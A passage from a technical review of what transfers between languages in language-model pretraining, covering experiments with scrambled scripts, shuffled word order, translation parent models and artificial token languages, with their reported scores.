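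The usual task is XNLI, in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives 33.3%.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, first tested the effect of script by replacing every character of English Wikipedia with an otherwise unused one. The resulting "Fake-English" had the same grammar and content as English but no tokens in common with other languages. When Fake-English replaced English as the source, accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.3% to 70.9% on Spanish, from 66.4% to 65.7% on Russian and from 60.1% to 59.6% on Hindi.

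They then shuffled the words within each sentence of both pretraining corpora. Accuracy fell to 62.5% on Spanish, 53.6% on Russian and 43.1% on Hindi. When they instead replaced the target corpus with random words at their natural frequencies, accuracy dropped to between 34% and 36%, close to chance. They concluded that "structural similarity" is crucial, but they define structure as everything about a language except its script. That includes word frequencies and how words change form, so their conclusion is much broader than a claim about syntax. Shuffling both corpora also removes word order altogether, so it doesn't test what happens when two languages have different word orders.

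#### Reversing one language

Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested the effect of word order in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. They trained a very small BERT on an English Bible and a copy of it with separate tokens. Their score, from 0 to 1, reflects how often a sentence or word has its counterpart in the other language as its nearest neighbor. It fell from 0.70 to 0.01 when they reversed the word order of every sentence in the copy, although the network still predicted the text about as well.

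In a repeat of the test with a full-sized BERT trained on English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text lowered German accuracy on XNLI from 57% to 41%, while Hindi accuracy stayed about the same.

So word order can matter a great deal. But no two human languages are mirror images, and part of the damage from reversing sentences may come from how BERT encodes position, which is to learn a separate vector for each position in the input. Reversing a sentence moves its first word to the last position, which varies with the sentence's length, and Dufter and Schütze suspect that the network can't learn to match the two positions.

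Content also mattered. When the network trained on one half of the Bible in English and the other half in Fake-English, the score dropped from 0.70 to 0.25, even though the two languages have identical grammar. The network had less text in each language and fit it less well, so not all of the drop is due to content. Still, the result shows how easily a difference between corpora could be mistaken for a difference between languages.

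#### Realistic changes of order

In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) tried milder edits. They paired each of four languages (English, French, Arabic and Hindi) with an edited copy of itself. In the realistic edit, they rearranged the words around nouns and verbs so that English followed French order and the other three followed English order. For each edit, the table shows how many points the network scored below one fine-tuned directly on the edited language, averaged over the four languages.

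| Edit to the copy | XNLI | Finding names | Labeling parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Realistic reordering | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Random order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Full reversal | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

A realistic difference in word order reduces transfer far less than a reversal does. However, the XNLI figure for reordering is weak evidence, because a network that had never seen the reordered text fell short by just 1.1 points. The reordered text still contained the same tokens, so the network could process it as slightly odd English.

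Deshpande and colleagues also changed the script and word order together. With English as the original language, adding a new script to the realistic reordering lowered scores by about 3 more points on XNLI, 6 on named-entity recognition and 1 on part-of-speech tagging. Adding it to random word order lowered them by about 20 more points on XNLI and over 40 on part-of-speech tagging. Shared tokens apparently help a network match up two languages when their word orders differ. Using Wikipedia for one language and general web text for the other, instead of Wikipedia for both, lowered named-entity recognition scores by up to 17 points.

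#### Order, grouping and co-occurrence

Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, went furthest in taking syntax apart. They distinguished three properties of a sentence:

- **Constituent order** is the order of the parts within a phrase, such as verb before object.
- **Composition** is the grouping of words into phrases, and of phrases into larger ones, regardless of order.
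- **Co-occurrence** is which words appear in the sentence at all.

They edited only the English text, in both pretraining and the task, and paired it with six unedited languages that had separate vocabularies. They first switched one feature at a time, for example by moving objects before verbs, as in Hindi and Turkish. XNLI accuracy in the other language changed by about a point at most, and they concluded that constituent order contributes very little.

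Their second test, in which the network must find a sentence's translation among up to 1,000 candidates, gives a different impression. Putting objects before verbs raised accuracy for Hindi (60.6% to 66.9%) and Turkish (58.9% to 64.5%), and lowered it for all four languages that put verbs before objects. Turning prepositions into postpositions produced the same pattern, so all twelve changes went in the direction the syntactic explanation predicts. Switching adjectives and nouns did not follow the pattern, and Chai and colleagues caution that this test is unstable.

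The edits were also small. They applied only to phrases with exactly two parts, and reversed about 3% of word pairs for the verb-object switch, 4% for prepositions and 0.5% for adjectives. Their small effect is therefore weak evidence about languages that differ throughout.

The more drastic edits reversed the order of about half of all word pairs. One version shuffled the parts of every phrase but kept each phrase together, while the other shuffled the words freely.

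| English text | XNLI: Spanish | XNLI: Russian | XNLI: Hindi | Retrieval: Spanish | Retrieval: Russian | Retrieval: Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Shuffled within phrases | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| Freely shuffled | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 |

On XNLI, removing the order barely reduced transfer, but removing the grouping as well eliminated nearly all of it. Accuracy in English remained at about 70% after free shuffling, so the network could still do the task in the language used to train it on the task. Chai and colleagues conclude that composition is the key to transfer between languages, and that order and co-occurrence contribute little.

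The case for composition is good, with two reservations. Order clearly matters for retrieval, where Russian lost 29 points. The conclusion about co-occurrence also conflicts with a result from K and colleagues, who shuffled both languages and found that Spanish still reached 62.5% accuracy on XNLI with no phrases left in either pretraining corpus. The setups differ, notably in that K and colleagues left the English task examples in their natural order. But another plausible explanation is that shuffling only one language hurts transfer because a shuffled language is hard to align with a natural one, whereas two shuffled languages can still be aligned through the words that appear together.

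Chai and colleagues also explain why earlier work found a large effect of word order. That work compared different natural languages, and those with the same word order as the target transferred 10% to 20% better. But most European languages put the verb before the object and many Central Asian ones don't, so comparing word orders partly meant comparing regions.

### Unrelated parents in machine translation

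Machine translation is closer to the frozen-network design because the training happens in sequence. Researchers first train a "parent" model on a language pair with plenty of data, then continue training it on a "child" pair with little. They score its translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Kocmi and Bojar (2018), in *Trivial Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, used English–Estonian as the child. Finnish is a close relative of Estonian, while Czech and Russian belong to a different family. For translation into Estonian, the scores were:

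| Parent | Parent sentence pairs (millions) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.03 |
| English–Finnish | 2.8 | 19.74 |
| English–Russian | 12.6 | 20.09 |
| English–Czech | 40.1 | 20.41 |

Kocmi and Bojar conclude that the size of the parent corpus matters more than relatedness. The table fits that conclusion, but they never compared a related and an unrelated parent trained on the same amount of data. In the other direction, from Estonian to English, the Finnish parent beat the Russian one (24.18 against 23.54) with less than a quarter of the sentences. Relatedness probably helps, and a large corpus can make up for its absence.

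All these parent models had also been trained on English. Kocmi and Bojar removed that advantage by using parents that shared no language with the child, such as Spanish–Russian. The gains shrank to between 0.49 and 0.78 BLEU, and the smallest, from Arabic–Russian, wasn't statistically significant. For comparison, training first on the child's own data with the translation direction reversed gained 0.30 BLEU. Much of the benefit from unrelated parents seems to come from the English they share with the child.

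Gains are far larger when the child has very little data. *In Neural Machine Translation, What Does Transfer Learning Transfer?* (Aji, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Burmese–English model with 18,000 sentence pairs scored 4.0 BLEU when trained alone and between 17.1 and 17.8 with transfer from a German or Russian parent. Indonesian and Turkish also improved, and neither parent was consistently better. These results are weak evidence about relatedness, though, because German and Russian are both unrelated to all three child languages.

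Aji and colleagues also tested parents that were not trained to translate. For Burmese, the score was 10.4 with a parent trained to copy English sentences, 8.3 with one trained to copy Chinese sentences, and 7.9 with one trained to replace each symbol in a random sequence with a fixed partner. So a parent trained without any human language gave more than a quarter of the gain from a translation parent. The substitution task can't have taught the network syntax, but it may have taught it to match each input position with an output position.

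### Syntactic distance in current models

Recent studies cover many more languages and still find that similarity predicts transfer, but which kind of similarity matters depends on the task. In the study by Blaschke and colleagues, syntactic similarity best predicted transfer in the grammatical tasks of labeling parts of speech and parsing. For sorting sentences by topic from their character sequences, the best predictor was overlap in three-character sequences. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies word order and head direction (whether the main word of a phrase comes first or last) as especially predictive features.

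In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of measurements for pretraining itself. Using models with 2 billion parameters, they estimated how much adding a second language to the training data helps or hinders the first, across 38 languages. They measured 80 pairs directly and inferred the rest from other training runs. Negative scores mean interference, and the mean score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family had a separate but weaker effect. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, many of which it hardly resembles. Since a shared script mainly means shared tokens, these results suggest a smaller role for syntax than the Spanish experiment, where no tokens could be shared.

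Better evidence for the role of syntax comes from experiments on models' internal vectors. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied four models and fifteen languages. For one language, they searched a model's internal vectors for a direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as *is* or *are*, then shifted the vectors along it while the model processed another language. This usually changed the corresponding choice, and the effect was stronger between syntactically similar languages for all three constructions they tried. Language family alone didn't explain the pattern, so shared ancestry is a less likely cause here.

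*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, on 17 languages. The more two languages differed in syntax, the worse a probe trained on one worked on the other (r = −0.66). But the benefit of altering the vectors to steer the model's behavior was not proportional to syntactic distance. These two studies disagree about interventions, so it remains unclear how far models reuse grammatical mechanisms in proportion to the similarity between languages. Even if a model trained on many languages together shares mechanisms among them, training on one language may not prepare a model well for learning another.

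### How much syntactic similarity could explain

The frozen-network results limit how much similarity can matter. Turkish, the least helpful human language, closed 64% of the gap between random text and Spanish, and Portuguese closed 93%. So everything that makes one foreign language a better source than another, whether syntax, ancestry or subject matter, accounts for at most 29 percentage points, a little under a third of what Portuguese contributed. Syntactic distance can account for only part of that difference, and the edited-language experiments suggest that the order of verbs and objects would account for a modest part.

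Any human language in the study provided the remaining 64%. Some of it doesn't require a human language, since crossing pairs closed 47% of the gap and Java closed 56%. These proportions could easily differ with another architecture or target language.

The limit also doesn't apply to syntax in the broader sense. Turkish and Spanish order their phrases differently, but both have phrases, and Chai and colleagues found that having phrases mattered far more than their order. A network could learn from any human language to group neighboring words, and the resulting gain wouldn't show up in a correlation with syntactic distance. It could also learn from any human language that certain words tend to appear together, which requires no grammar. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires text with the same words but no phrase structure.

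## Shuffled text and word co-occurrence

A shuffled sentence has the same words as the original but no phrases, so pretraining on shuffled text tests how much a network can gain from co-occurrence alone. These experiments draw on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis (1954) that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. For example, *nurse* and *doctor* both appear near *patient* and *hospital*, and a program can detect this by counting, without using grammar.

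### Co-occurrence in pairs and in threes

The usual measure for two words is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often they share a sentence with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of sentences that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. Say *doctor* is in 50 of 1,000 sentences and *patient* is in 40. By chance alone, they would appear together in two sentences (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). If they appear together in 20, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 3.3. A PMI of zero means the presence of one word gives no information about the presence of the other.

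Higher-order co-occurrence involves three or more words, and it can exist where every pair has a PMI of zero. Take a corpus of four sentences:

- The soup is hot.
- The dog barked.
- He bought mustard.
- She put mustard on the hot dog.

*Hot*, *dog* and *mustard* each appear in two of the four sentences, and each pair appears together in one. That is the rate expected by chance (½ × ½ = ¼), so the pair counts show no association. But the one sentence with both *hot* and *dog* also contains *mustard*, so all three words appear together twice as often as expected by chance (¼ instead of ⅛).

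Sinha and colleagues point out that word2vec, a 2013 method for computing word vectors, learns something close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of nearby words. A masked-prediction Transformer uses the whole sentence at once, so it can combine *hot* and *dog* to predict *mustard*. Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change how often words appear in the same sentence.

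### RoBERTa on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a masked-prediction Transformer with 125 million parameters, on several versions of the same 16 GB of English books and Wikipedia articles. In the main version, they shuffled the words within every sentence so that none kept its original position. In a milder version, they kept runs of four words together and shuffled the runs. To remove co-occurrence as well, they drew each word independently, according to its frequency in the whole corpus, which they call unigram sampling. They also trained a model on natural text without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the input.

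They then fine-tuned every model on task examples in normal word order. The averages below cover six GLUE tasks and PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. MNLI, one of the six GLUE tasks, is the English counterpart of XNLI.

| Pretraining text | Average accuracy | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 88.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 87.3 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
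| Words shuffled within sentences | 85.3 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled within 512-token passages | 78.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| Natural order, no position embeddings | 71.0 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Unigram sampling | 70.1 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | 67.3 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the words lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, while unigram sampling lowered them by between 18 and 19. Preserving which words share a sentence therefore recovers roughly four fifths of the loss from unigram sampling. Word frequencies alone helped little. Unigram sampling scored less than three points above random weights, and no better than a corpus in which every word was equally common.

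Shuffling words across longer passages recovered only about half of the gap. This fits the co-occurrence account, because mixing words from neighboring sentences obscures which words belong together.

#### Where the word order comes from

The surprising result is on PAWS, where the model pretrained on shuffled sentences reached 89.7%. Many PAWS sentence pairs share nearly all their words, as in *the teacher thanked the student* and *the student thanked the teacher*, so a model that ignores word order should fail.

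PAWS requires word order, but the model pretrained on shuffled text learned enough of it from the PAWS examples during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those examples too, its score on normal sentences fell to 73.3%, and the score of the model pretrained on natural text fell to 72.0%. Both scores varied widely between seeds, but the drop is large.

Models pretrained on natural text still need fewer task examples. Sinha and colleagues trained models on growing blocks of task data, up to 10,000 examples, and measured the loss on each next block. The model pretrained on natural text had the lowest total loss on every task. Its advantage was large on PAWS, especially at the beginning, and shrank as fine-tuning continued. The small drop in performance from shuffling thus depends partly on having plenty of task data.

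CoLA, a GLUE task excluded from the average, tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is acceptable English. The correlation with human judgments fell from 0.52 to 0.31 with pretraining on shuffled sentences and to 0.01 with unigram sampling. The results varied too much between seeds to tell how much of the drop to 0.31 is real.

### What the probes measured

Sinha and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained models represented syntax. They trained small parsers on the models' internal vectors to find which word depends on which. On a standard English treebank, the parsers found 87.0% of these dependencies with the model pretrained on natural text and 79.4% with the one pretrained on shuffled text.

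Even with the control model, which was trained on unigram samples that contain neither word order nor co-occurrence, the parser found 80.1% of the links. The parser must have learned most of the syntax from the annotated sentences, so the previous result is weak evidence that a model can learn syntax from shuffled text.

A similar problem affects a test of world knowledge. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) gave the same models analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the United States". The shuffled models scored about as well as the natural one, but so did the model trained on unigram samples, so word co-occurrence can't explain the scores.

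The results were different when the models were tested without any extra training. Sinha and colleagues masked a verb in sentences like *The label on the bottles ___ red* and checked whether the model gave *is* a higher probability than *are*. On one set of these sentences from Wikipedia, the natural model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, where guessing gives 50%. On a second set, shuffling lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 70.7%. On a third set, which used sentences with randomly substituted words, the natural model was right only 68.7% of the time, and shuffling made no difference.

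A simpler probe is less likely to learn syntax itself. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used a single linear map, fitted so that words a few links apart in the syntactic tree are close together. In five models trained on normal text, the map's success at recovering a grammatical relation depended mostly on how far apart the related words were and how varied the relation's head words were. Vigneaux and colleagues could not reproduce any of their results with Sinha's shuffled model. This fits the verb tests, which suggest that little usable syntax was present before fine-tuning.

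### Order left over in shuffled text

One row of the table doesn't fit the co-occurrence account well. A model without position embeddings receives each passage as an unordered bag of words, which keeps every co-occurrence intact. By that account, it should have done about as well as the model trained on shuffled passages, but it scored nearly eight points lower, barely above unigram sampling.

Part of the reason is that a model without position embeddings must make the same prediction for every masked token in a passage, since it can't tell one from another. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, measured how much this hurts prediction in an artificial language whose true probabilities they could calculate. Removing position embeddings made little difference with one masked token per sentence, but the difference grew as they masked more tokens.

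But if the shuffling had been complete, position embeddings shouldn't have helped either, because every missing word would be equally likely in every blank. Word order in fine-tuning also explains little of the gap. On MNLI, shuffling both the fine-tuning and the test examples lowered the sentence-shuffled model's score by only about three points, and it still scored 16 points above the model without position embeddings. This suggests that the shuffled text still contained some order.

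Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found three ways this could happen. The most direct is shuffling the text before splitting words into tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits *unhappiness* into *un*, *happi* and *ness*. Shuffling the words of *Her unhappiness surprised everyone* might give *everyone Her surprised unhappiness*, which keeps the three pieces together and in order. Shuffling the tokens instead might give *ness everyone un surprised Her happi*. Sinha and colleagues shuffled words, so their model could learn from the pieces that adjacent positions belong together. Punctuation marks also stayed attached to their words, and the first word of each sentence kept its capital letter.

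Short sentences keep some of their word order by chance when shuffled. *She slept well* has only two shuffles in which every word moves, *slept well she* and *well she slept*, and each preserves one of the two original pairs of neighbors. A fully random shuffle leaves about one such pair intact on average, however long the sentence is. One pair is a substantial part of the original order in a five-word sentence, which has only four pairs, but hardly matters in a 30-word sentence, which has 29.

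Sentence length leaks information more subtly. *Thank* occurs mostly in short, formulaic sentences such as *Thank you*. Even if the shuffle turns this into *you thank*, the word remains close to both ends of its sentence. Words typical of long sentences can appear at much later positions, so position carries some information about the kind of word. Ravishankar and colleagues demonstrated this with very small models trained on randomly sampled words. Nearby positions acquired related embeddings when short and long sentences had different word frequencies, but the position embeddings showed no structure when all sentences drew on the same frequencies. Sentence length therefore helps a model learn that positions have an order, although it doesn't show whether *thank* comes before *you*.

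Sinha and colleagues checked another possible leak themselves. They had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length may all have been shuffled the same way, which a model could learn to reverse. Varying the seed across the corpus barely changed most scores, and the PAWS score rose slightly to 92.0%.

#### How much the leaks matter

Ravishankar and colleagues tested for remaining word order by training a simple classifier on Sinha's models to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, it was right 80.4% of the time with the natural model, 71.8% with the shuffled one and 50.2% with the one without position embeddings. They conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about natural word order. However, the classifier may have picked up only each word's place in the input, which position embeddings provide and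 a model can pass on without any knowledge of English word order.

The shuffled model's attention patterns are better evidence. Even in the first layer, its heads tended to attend to adjacent tokens, which would be useless if adjacent tokens were unrelated.

Ravishankar and colleagues didn't fine-tune a full-sized model on text shuffled after tokenization, so we don't know how many of the recovered points came from the leaks. The model trained on shuffled passages gives a rough idea. Shuffling a passage of several hundred words leaves almost no neighboring words next to each other, though the pieces of each word stay together. The model recovered about half of the gap instead of four fifths. But the longer shuffle also weakens the co-occurrence information, so the difference can't all be due to leaked order.

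### Tasks that need word order

The stronger part of the reply is about the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. Scores are accuracy or F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

| Task | Natural order | Shuffled words | Unigram sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
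| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| CommitmentBank (what a speaker implies) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
| Words in Context (word senses) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

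Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on COPA and MultiRC, similar to the drop on GLUE, and by 8.1 points on the other six tasks. By the same measure as before, sentence-level co-occurrence recovers about 83% of the gap on COPA and MultiRC but only 54% on the other six, and it recovers none of the gap on the Winograd schemas.

The pronoun puzzles show why. In *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, *Sid* and *Mark* are equally likely to appear with *explained* and *convince*. To work out that *he* is Sid, a model needs to know who did the explaining, and in English that depends on word order. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, which eliminates many of the cases where co-occurrence would be enough.

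Ordinary text contains far fewer such cases. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) started from scrambled sentences and searched for the order to which GPT-2, a next-token model, assigned the highest probability. The words of *The hungry cat chased the scared mouse* also form a sentence with the roles reversed, but one version is much more plausible. GLUE models lost little or no accuracy on sentences scrambled and reordered this way, so the original order had added almost nothing that couldn't be inferred from the words.

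This explains why GLUE is a weak test of word order, but it doesn't mean that order is unnecessary in pretraining. GPT-2 could predict the order because it had trained on normal text. Sinha's model, which had trained on shuffled text, apparently couldn't, judging by its results on masked verbs.

### Next-token models

All of these results come from masked-prediction models, but most current language models predict the next token. Word order should matter more for next-token models because they see only the preceding words. However, most of the recent experiments measure how well a model learns to predict shuffled text, not how well training on shuffled text prepares it for other tasks.

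Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared models from GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. For each kind of shuffle, they measured how much higher perplexity was than on normal English:

| Model | Same rearrangement for each sentence length | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +58.3% | +83.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +36.6% | +91.8% |
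| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +21.8% | +33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +17.0% | +39.3% |

Larger models handle an unusual order better when it follows a rule, but within each model family, a random shuffle hurts larger models slightly more. Some of that harm is unavoidable, since random order makes the text less predictable and leaves no rule to learn. The larger models had also trained on natural text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them, so the results don't show what a network would learn from shuffled text alone.

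Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on European Parliament speeches in ten languages and applied one fixed rearrangement to all sentences of the same length, which adds almost no randomness. They also removed capital letters and punctuation. The loss still rose in every language as the order became more irregular. Reversing the sentences had little effect, so next-token models seem to benefit from a regular order rather than from human word order in particular. Part of the increase may occur because the models read left to right, while the rearrangement depends on the length of the whole sentence.

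In the same experiment, shuffling tokens instead of words raised the loss further, particularly in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words usually split into more pieces. A model can therefore use the order of pieces within a word, which Sinha's corpus preserved because its words were shuffled before tokenization.

Researchers disagree on whether next-token models learn natural languages more easily than altered ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on versions of them with altered word order, and found no consistent preference for the natural languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) ran a similar comparison and found a moderate preference for them.

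Shuffling text at test time provides a closer parallel to Sinha's comparison. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models written-out reasoning for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and had them extract the answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% with the words shuffled, and below 3% with random words drawn at the same frequencies. A model that had only been pretrained did about as well on shuffled text as its fine-tuned version. But these models had learned from text in normal order, and shuffled reasoning may still contain the answer as a number, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned from shuffled text.

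Order matters more in the few experiments that measure transfer in next-token models. Hu and colleagues replaced their crossing-bracket language with three imitations, which matched only the frequencies of its single tokens, pairs or triples. All three prepared a model for English less well than the original, and the single-token version was the worst. Fittschen and colleagues found that sequences of part-of-speech tags, which keep the order of English but drop its words, also gave a model a head start. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), shuffling the tokens within algorithm-generated sequences removed the entire benefit for all five source tasks.

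These results don't contradict Sinha's, because the pretraining sources differ in what can transfer from them besides order. RoBERTa's pretraining and fine-tuning data contained the same English words, so it could reuse what it had learned about which words occur together. Brackets and tokens from a sorting task have no meaning that could transfer to English or chemistry. So co-occurrence can explain much of RoBERTa's success on GLUE without explaining why piano music helps with Spanish. Testing whether learning co-occurrence helps by itself requires tokens that mean nothing in the target language, as in artificial corpora that match only the word and bigram frequencies of English.

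## Artificial languages that vary one property at a time

In these experiments, an artificial language is a program that generates sequences of numbered tokens according to a fixed rule. Researchers pretrain a network on its output, change the rule, pretrain a second network, and compare the two on natural language. Because the tokens have no meaning, a network can't carry over knowledge of particular words, only ways of relating tokens to each other.

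It is hard to change one property without changing others. In the Spanish experiment, for example, the nested and crossing corpora also differed in the distances between paired tokens.

### From random tokens to matched pairs

In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee used masked prediction to pretrain a small RoBERTa (8 layers, 41 million weights) on each of their corpora. The artificial corpora had about 100 million tokens each, in sequences of 100 to 120, with a vocabulary of 29,995 numbers. Chiang and Lee then assigned every number to an unrelated piece of an English word and fine-tuned all the weights on six GLUE tasks, with three seeds. Without pretraining, the network averaged about 62 points. The table shows how many points each corpus added, first for all six tasks and then without STS-B, the sentence-similarity task that also dominated the averages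 in their earlier study.

| Pretraining data | How the generator works | Six tasks | Without STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draws every token with equal probability | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Unigram | Draws tokens with English word frequencies | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Bigram | Matches English frequencies of adjacent pairs | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Repeated tokens | Writes each token twice in a row | +7.2 | +4.6 |
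| Nested pairs | Opens a pair or closes the latest one | +12.0 | +5.8 |
| Long crossing pairs | Writes each token twice, then shuffles the sequence | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Kannada | – | +14.7 | +6.7 |
| English | – | +20.5 | +11.5 |

Token frequencies contribute little to transfer, even the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The unigram and crossing corpora draw their tokens from the same distribution and differ only in that every token in the crossing corpus has a matching token elsewhere in the sequence. This adds 13 points, or nearly 5 when STS-B is excluded. In preliminary runs, Chiang and Lee also built nested and crossing pairs from equally likely tokens and found no statistically significant difference.

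Crossing pairs beat nested ones by 2.5 points, but their links are much longer. In a fully shuffled sequence of 110 tokens, paired tokens are 37 positions apart on average, compared with about 5 in the nested corpus. When Chiang and Lee limited crossing links to 4 positions, the gain was 10.7 points, and with a limit of 6 it was 13.5, so nested pairs fall between the two. Without STS-B, nested and crossing pairs tie. This experiment is not good evidence that nesting helps or hurts.

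The gains depended on keeping the pretrained embeddings. When Chiang and Lee replaced them with random ones before fine-tuning, the networks did no better than networks without pretraining. Yet it made no difference which number stood for which piece of English, so the embeddings can't have supplied any meaning. Perhaps the pretrained layers only work with embeddings of the general kind they had during pretraining, and fine-tuning on GLUE doesn't turn random embeddings into that kind.

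### Dependencies on several tokens at once

A word often depends on a group of neighbors rather than on just one. Chiang and Lee imitated this with a generator called Shuffle-*N*, which picks *N* consecutive numbers, shuffles them, and starts again from a new random number. With *N* = 4, a sequence might begin 57 55 58 56 9013 9010 9012 9011. If the 57 is blank, it can be identified only from the other three numbers in its block together. The useful context extends at most *N* − 1 positions in either direction, so *N* controls how far the dependencies reach.

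| Points gained | *N* = 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | 4.7 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| STS-B | 8.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 34.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 |
| Other five tasks | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The average rises with *N*, and Chiang and Lee conclude that longer dependencies make better source data. But from *N* = 6 onwards, the whole rise comes from one task, STS-B, and they say they don't know why. STS-B has only 5,700 training examples, which may be too few to teach a network to compare distant words. That can't be the full explanation, because MRPC, a paraphrase task with even fewer examples, shows no such trend.

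Chiang and Lee confirmed that the networks still use context at the distances they learned in pretraining when they process English. They masked the middle token of English passages and looked for the position where this made the network's prediction most uncertain. With Shuffle-4, that position was mostly within three tokens of the middle. With nested pairs, the results alternated between high and low as the distance grew. This pattern comes from the corpus, where everything between the two members of a nested pair is itself made of complete pairs, so the distance between them is always odd. Attending to odd distances can hardly be useful for English, so at least some of what transfers is irrelevant to it.

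### Matching words as a shortcut

Another test suggests where some of the GLUE gains may come from. In the QNLI task, the network decides whether a sentence answers a question. The correct sentence often repeats words from the question, so a network can do fairly well by looking for shared words. To check for this, Chiang and Lee paired each question with a copy of itself. The correct response is always no, because a question doesn't answer itself.

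The network pretrained on nested pairs scored 79.4% on ordinary QNLI, above the Kannada network's 76.8%, but only 1.0% on the copied questions. The Kannada network scored 8.6% on the copied questions and the English network 64.8%. The bigram network scored 53.8% on them, but it barely beat chance on ordinary QNLI.

A network without pretraining scored 0.1%, so artificial data didn't create this weakness, but it did make the shortcut more useful. A corpus of identical pairs gives a network practice at noticing repeated tokens, and repeated words are a useful clue in both QNLI and STS-B. Shuffle-4 contains few repeats, yet it also improved QNLI (71.1%, against 62.1% without pretraining) and led to the same failure on copied questions (1.1%). Any practice at comparing tokens may therefore help a network exploit shared words. A score close to Kannada's doesn't mean brackets prepare a network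 for English sentences the way a human language does.

### Co-occurrence and nesting in frozen networks

Ri and Tsuruoka used the frozen-network test instead, with English as the target. They pretrained three-layer LSTMs and Transformers of equal size. Each pretraining corpus had 12.8 million sentences, with sentence lengths copied from English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 32,000. They pretrained three networks per corpus, fitted new embeddings to each network three times, and measured perplexity on single sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus.

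One of their corpora isolates the kind of co-occurrence that survives when someone shuffles a sentence. For every sentence *s*, the generator draws a random topic vector *c*, and then draws each word *w* independently with probability

$$p(w \mid s) \propto \exp(\vec{c}_s \cdot \vec{v}_w),$$

where *v* is a fixed random vector of ten numbers for each word. Words with similar vectors tend to share sentences, but their order is random. Pretraining on this corpus gave lower perplexity than frozen random weights. So learning to use co-occurrence helps a network predict English even when the words that occur together in the source have nothing to do with English.

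Ri and Tsuruoka's corpora of pairs differ in two ways. The pairs either nest or lie in random order, and their two members are either identical (5 … 5) or different (an opening 5 and a closing 5). The average perplexities were:

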